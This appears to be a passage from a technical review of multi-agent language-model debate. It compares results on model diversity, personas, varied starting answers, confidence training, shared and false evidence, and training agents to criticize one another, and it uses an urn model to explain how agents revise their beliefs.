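If agents form an echo chamber because they share a model or evidence, a group should do better when its agents run on different models, start from different answers or read different material, even though they all still aim to answer correctly. If the shared objective is the cause, these changes should make little difference.

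### Groups of different models

Wynn and colleagues ran two-round debates among three agents, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B in all ten possible combinations. The table shows how many percentage points the vote after debate gained or lost compared with a vote on the agents' first answers.

| Group | Common-sense questions | MMLU (school subjects) | School word problems |
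|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 3 Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| 3 Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| 1 of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

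On average, debate lowered scores by 2.0 points in the mixed groups and 2.5 points in the groups of identical models, so mixing models hardly changed the effect of debate. Each figure comes from 100 questions sampled five times, and changes of two or three points could be due to chance.

The group's mix of models mattered more than its size. The two groups that combined only GPT-4o-mini and Llama gained 0.7 points on average, while the five mixed groups with Mistral lost 3.1. The group with two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost 7 to 8 points on every test, even though the Llama agents could outvote the Mistral agent. Three Llama agents lost about 4 points, so the weaker Mistral agent seems to account for roughly half of the mixed group's loss. Across the groups, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, especially when no peer shared their right answer.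 Jiang and colleagues saw a similar failure in collaborative debates between strong models from different developers.

A debate uses more model calls than a vote on the agents' first answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debate with a vote that used the same number of calls. They formed 80 teams of three different models from a pool of 19 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Each team debated for three rounds, which takes nine responses. For the vote, each model in the team answered three times alone, and a program took the most common of the nine answers. Across four tests of mathematics and knowledge, debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. Debate trailed by a similar margin on a second sample of questions. Teams of five agents built from four models did about equally well with either method.

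Combining different models did help, but mainly through voting. In 19 cases, a debating team of weak or mid-level models beat its best member working alone by at least 10 points on knowledge questions. In those cases, voting without discussion produced an average gain of 16.4 points, compared with 13.5 for debate.

Ferreira and colleagues also measured how often a team overturned a wrong majority among its first answers. Mixed teams did so 63.7% of the time and teams of identical models 42.9%. This supports the idea that sharing a model makes errors harder to correct, as does Okawa's finding that mixed groups settled on milder biases. But in a mixed team, two weak models may outvote a strong one on a question that the strong one finds easy, whereas a wrong majority among copies usually means that the question is hard for all of them.

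A technical fault can make debate look worse than it is. The transcript grows every round, and once it fills the space available for a prompt, agents return empty answers, which scoring programs count as wrong. When Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected debates between copies of the same model with more prompt space, debate's deficit against voting fell from 1.8 points to 0.1.

### Personas

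Giving copies of one model different characters is a cheaper way to vary a group. Ferreira and colleagues used 50 unusual ones, such as a pirate captain and a Zen master who speaks in riddles. To measure how much a team's characters differ, they compared the debating model's embeddings of the descriptions, which gives each pair a similarity of at most 1. For three characters with similarities a, b and c, the diversity score is the determinant

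D = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c².

Three identical characters score 0. If all three similarities are 0.9, the score is 0.03, and if they are all 0.5, it is 0.5.

For each of 23 models, Ferreira and colleagues tested eleven teams of characters, ranging from the least to the most diverse. On three of the tests, the least diverse teams scored 4.2 to 7.3 points lower than a debate without characters. The most diverse teams lost somewhat less. Playing any character seems to make these models less accurate. More capable models lost less accuracy, so the result may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

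The test provides little evidence about differences of opinion, because teams with more diverse characters disagreed no more often in their first answers. Varying the sampling temperature between agents was no more useful, changing the accuracy of a vote by less than half a point.

### Different starting answers

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* varied the answers directly. A model answered each question ten times, and the debate started from five of those answers, chosen to include as many different ones as possible. If seven of the ten answers to the socks-and-dishes problem are 120, two are 180 and one is 240, five picked at random include 180 about 78% of the time, while five chosen for variety always include it.

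Variety therefore raises the chance that the right answer is present when the debate begins, but it doesn't change how agents revise their beliefs. In the urn model, their expected belief in the right answer is still constant from round to round.

The proof that varied starting answers make success more likely uses the sum

P(success) = Σ P(success | S = s) × P(S = s),

where S is the number of different answers at the start. Picking varied answers makes high values of S more likely. If the chance of success never falls as S rises, the sum can't get smaller.

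That condition can fail. If six of the ten answers are 180, the right answer, and the other four all differ from one another, five answers picked at random contain three 180s on average. The most varied set of five contains only one, so the right answer loses its majority.

The share of questions with at least one right starting answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rise for Qwen is surprisingly large, since the average number of different answers grew only from 1.45 to 1.61, and about three in four of the added answers would have to be right to produce it.

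### Stated confidence

Each agent rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10, and in later rounds its peers can give more weight to answers with higher ratings. In the urn model, an answer adds more balls the more confident the agent is in it.

Suppose an agent has two balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one, and it reads two right answers and three wrong ones. If every answer counts as one ball, its belief in the right answer stays at 0.4. If the right answers come with more confidence and count as 1.5 balls each, its belief becomes

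(2 + 3) / (5 + 3 + 3) ≈ 0.45.

If the wrong answers are the confident ones and count as 1.5 balls each, its belief falls to 0.35. Confidence moves a group toward the truth only if agents are on average more confident when they are right.

Language models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so the researchers trained the agents to rate themselves better. Each response earned a reward for being correct and a second reward proportional to

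z × log(w) + (1 − z) × log(1 − w),

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w is the stated confidence as a fraction. Before scaling, a wrong answer costs 2.3 at 90% confidence and 0.7 at 50%. Every agent had this same reward, and none gained from another's mistake.

The table averages accuracy over six sets of questions. The debates had five agents and five rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
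|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with varied starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Debate with varied starting answers and training on correctness alone | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Varied starting answers alone raised the accuracy of debate by 4.6 points for Qwen and 2.8 for Llama. Estornell and Liu's diversity pruning, which keeps unusual answers between rounds, usually lowered accuracy, so variety may help mainly at the start. The last two rows show the effect of confidence alone, which added about two points for Qwen and one for Llama.

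The lead over voting is less certain. The vote used five answers from an untrained model, while the full method started with ten answers, ran several rounds of debate and trained on four of the six question sets. A vote among as many answers as the debate generated would have been a fairer comparison.

### Agents with the same evidence

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat read the same text and judge whether it supported a claim. One played a skeptic, one an advocate for the claim and one a subject expert. Each copy gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and then gave a second verdict.

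Across 1,950 claims from six collections, the second round added little that was new. Ji measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from the first-round arguments, and the median was 0.068, where 0 means no difference. A short objection that identifies a decisive flaw could also score low, so a low score doesn't make the second round useless. On one collection, the panel was right 83.6% of the time when agents could read the earlier arguments and 78.8% when they could not.

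The copies also tended to make the same mistakes. By the formula for effective voters, the correlations Ji reports make the three agents equivalent to roughly 1.1 to 1.4 independent voters, depending on the collection. On five of the six collections, the advocate's errors overlapped less with the skeptic's than with the expert's, so opposed roles may create some independence even when the agents share a model. But a skeptic that rejects too many claims and an advocate that accepts too many will also err on different claims, even if neither extracts more information from the text.

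Ji then had a program rewrite the three roles' instructions in seven ways. The best version judged seven more of the 120 test claims correctly than the original did. The original panel had declined to give a verdict on all seven. Every version got another 49 claims wrong. Ji suggests giving agents different evidence but did not test this. The study also can't show whether the panel beat a single judge, because the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini.

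### Agents with false evidence

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* varied the evidence by giving one, two or all three agents a passage containing a false fact, while any others saw only the question. All the agents were told to improve the current solution, and none were told to deceive. For comparison, three agents with the same passages answered alone and voted. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

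With one misinformed agent, debate was never reliably better than the vote, and on moral judgments it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. During debate, the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the other two, who could otherwise have outvoted it.

When two or three agents were misinformed, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points for GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS. For Llama, debate helped on fewer tasks and scored about 7 points below the vote on common-sense reading. One correctly informed agent can correct the other two, but when all three are misinformed, no agent has better information, so the gain must come from the discussion itself or from having several chances to doubt the passage. A control in which misinformed agents revised their answers alone would have distinguished between these explanations.

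The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than its peers in any single disagreement, but it disagreed more often, differing from a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for uninformed agents. Peers adopted its answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

True information had more influence than false information on some tasks. On common-sense reading, one agent with a helpful true passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain that three did, while one agent with a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the loss that three did. Agents with a common aim can therefore pass on useful facts and discount some misleading ones, at least when the question gives them something to check the facts against.

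The researchers also tested two remedies. Adding a sentence that warned that extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents were misinformed, with no measurable loss when the passage was true. Adding a separate agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy. These debates used only passages that two models had confirmed as misleading, so the results reflect the harm done by unusually effective misinformation.

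A more direct test of shared evidence would give each agent a different part of the true evidence and score the group's answers. Wan and colleagues divided true facts among agents, but their moral and news questions had no answer key.

### Training agents to criticize with a common reward

*Learning from Self-Debate* tested whether rewarding correct answers could teach agents to find each other's mistakes. The researchers had a model answer each mathematics problem eight times. In the more successful of two versions, they took one response with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and presented one as the model's own work and the other as another agent's. They prompted the model to find the conflicts, criticize the faulty steps and switch if the other agent was right. A correct final answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, with no extra reward for agreeing or winning.

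The table shows accuracy for five copies of each model before and after one round of debate, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary training used the same reward, but the model always answered alone.

| Model | Ordinary training, vote → debate | Debate training, vote → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 33.6% | 34.1% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 57.7% |
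| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 61.6% |

Debate changed accuracy by less than a point after ordinary training, but added 1.7 to 4.9 points after debate training. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the difference. Qwen3-4B still scored 55.8% after debate when its debate training was cut from 200 steps to 125, which took less computation than the full ordinary training.

Agents also revised their answers more sensibly. With Qwen3-4B, they changed a wrong answer to a right one 9.4% of the time instead of 5.3%, and a right answer to a wrong one 2.2% of the time instead of 3.3%. A judge model rated their criticism at only 3.7 out of 9, up from 3.2. Mixing in agents with different training didn't help, as the best mixed team scored 56.9%, slightly below the 57.7% of five identical debate-trained copies. Two of the four problem sets are AIME competitions with only 30 problems each. Accuracy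 can also rise while agents agree unanimously on wrong answers more often, as happened in Batra and colleagues' experiment.

To explain the gain, the researchers add a term for criticism to the urn model. After reading n answers, an agent adds m extra balls according to its own critique of them. Let δ be the expected number of these balls that go to the right answer, minus the number that its current belief p would predict. If the urn held A balls before, the expected new belief is

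E[p′] = p + δ / (A + m + n).

Suppose p is 0.4 and A, m and n are all 5. A critique that only repeats the agent's current belief puts two of the five extra balls on the right answer, and the expected belief doesn't change. A critique that puts three there makes δ equal to 1 and raises the expected belief to about 0.47. The urn then holds 15 balls, so an equally good critique raises the expected belief by only 0.04 in the next round.

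In this model, an opposed objective would help only if it also raised δ.

After debate training, the five copies still shared a model, evidence and an objective, yet debate now improved their answers. Agents with a shared objective can therefore correct each other if that objective is to be right and they can tell good reasoning from bad. The agents in Wynn and colleagues' mixed groups also shared an aim but used different models, and they still gave up right answers. None of these experiments tests whether telling agents to reach agreement makes debate worse, or whether rewarding one agent for another's failure would teach criticism better than a common reward.
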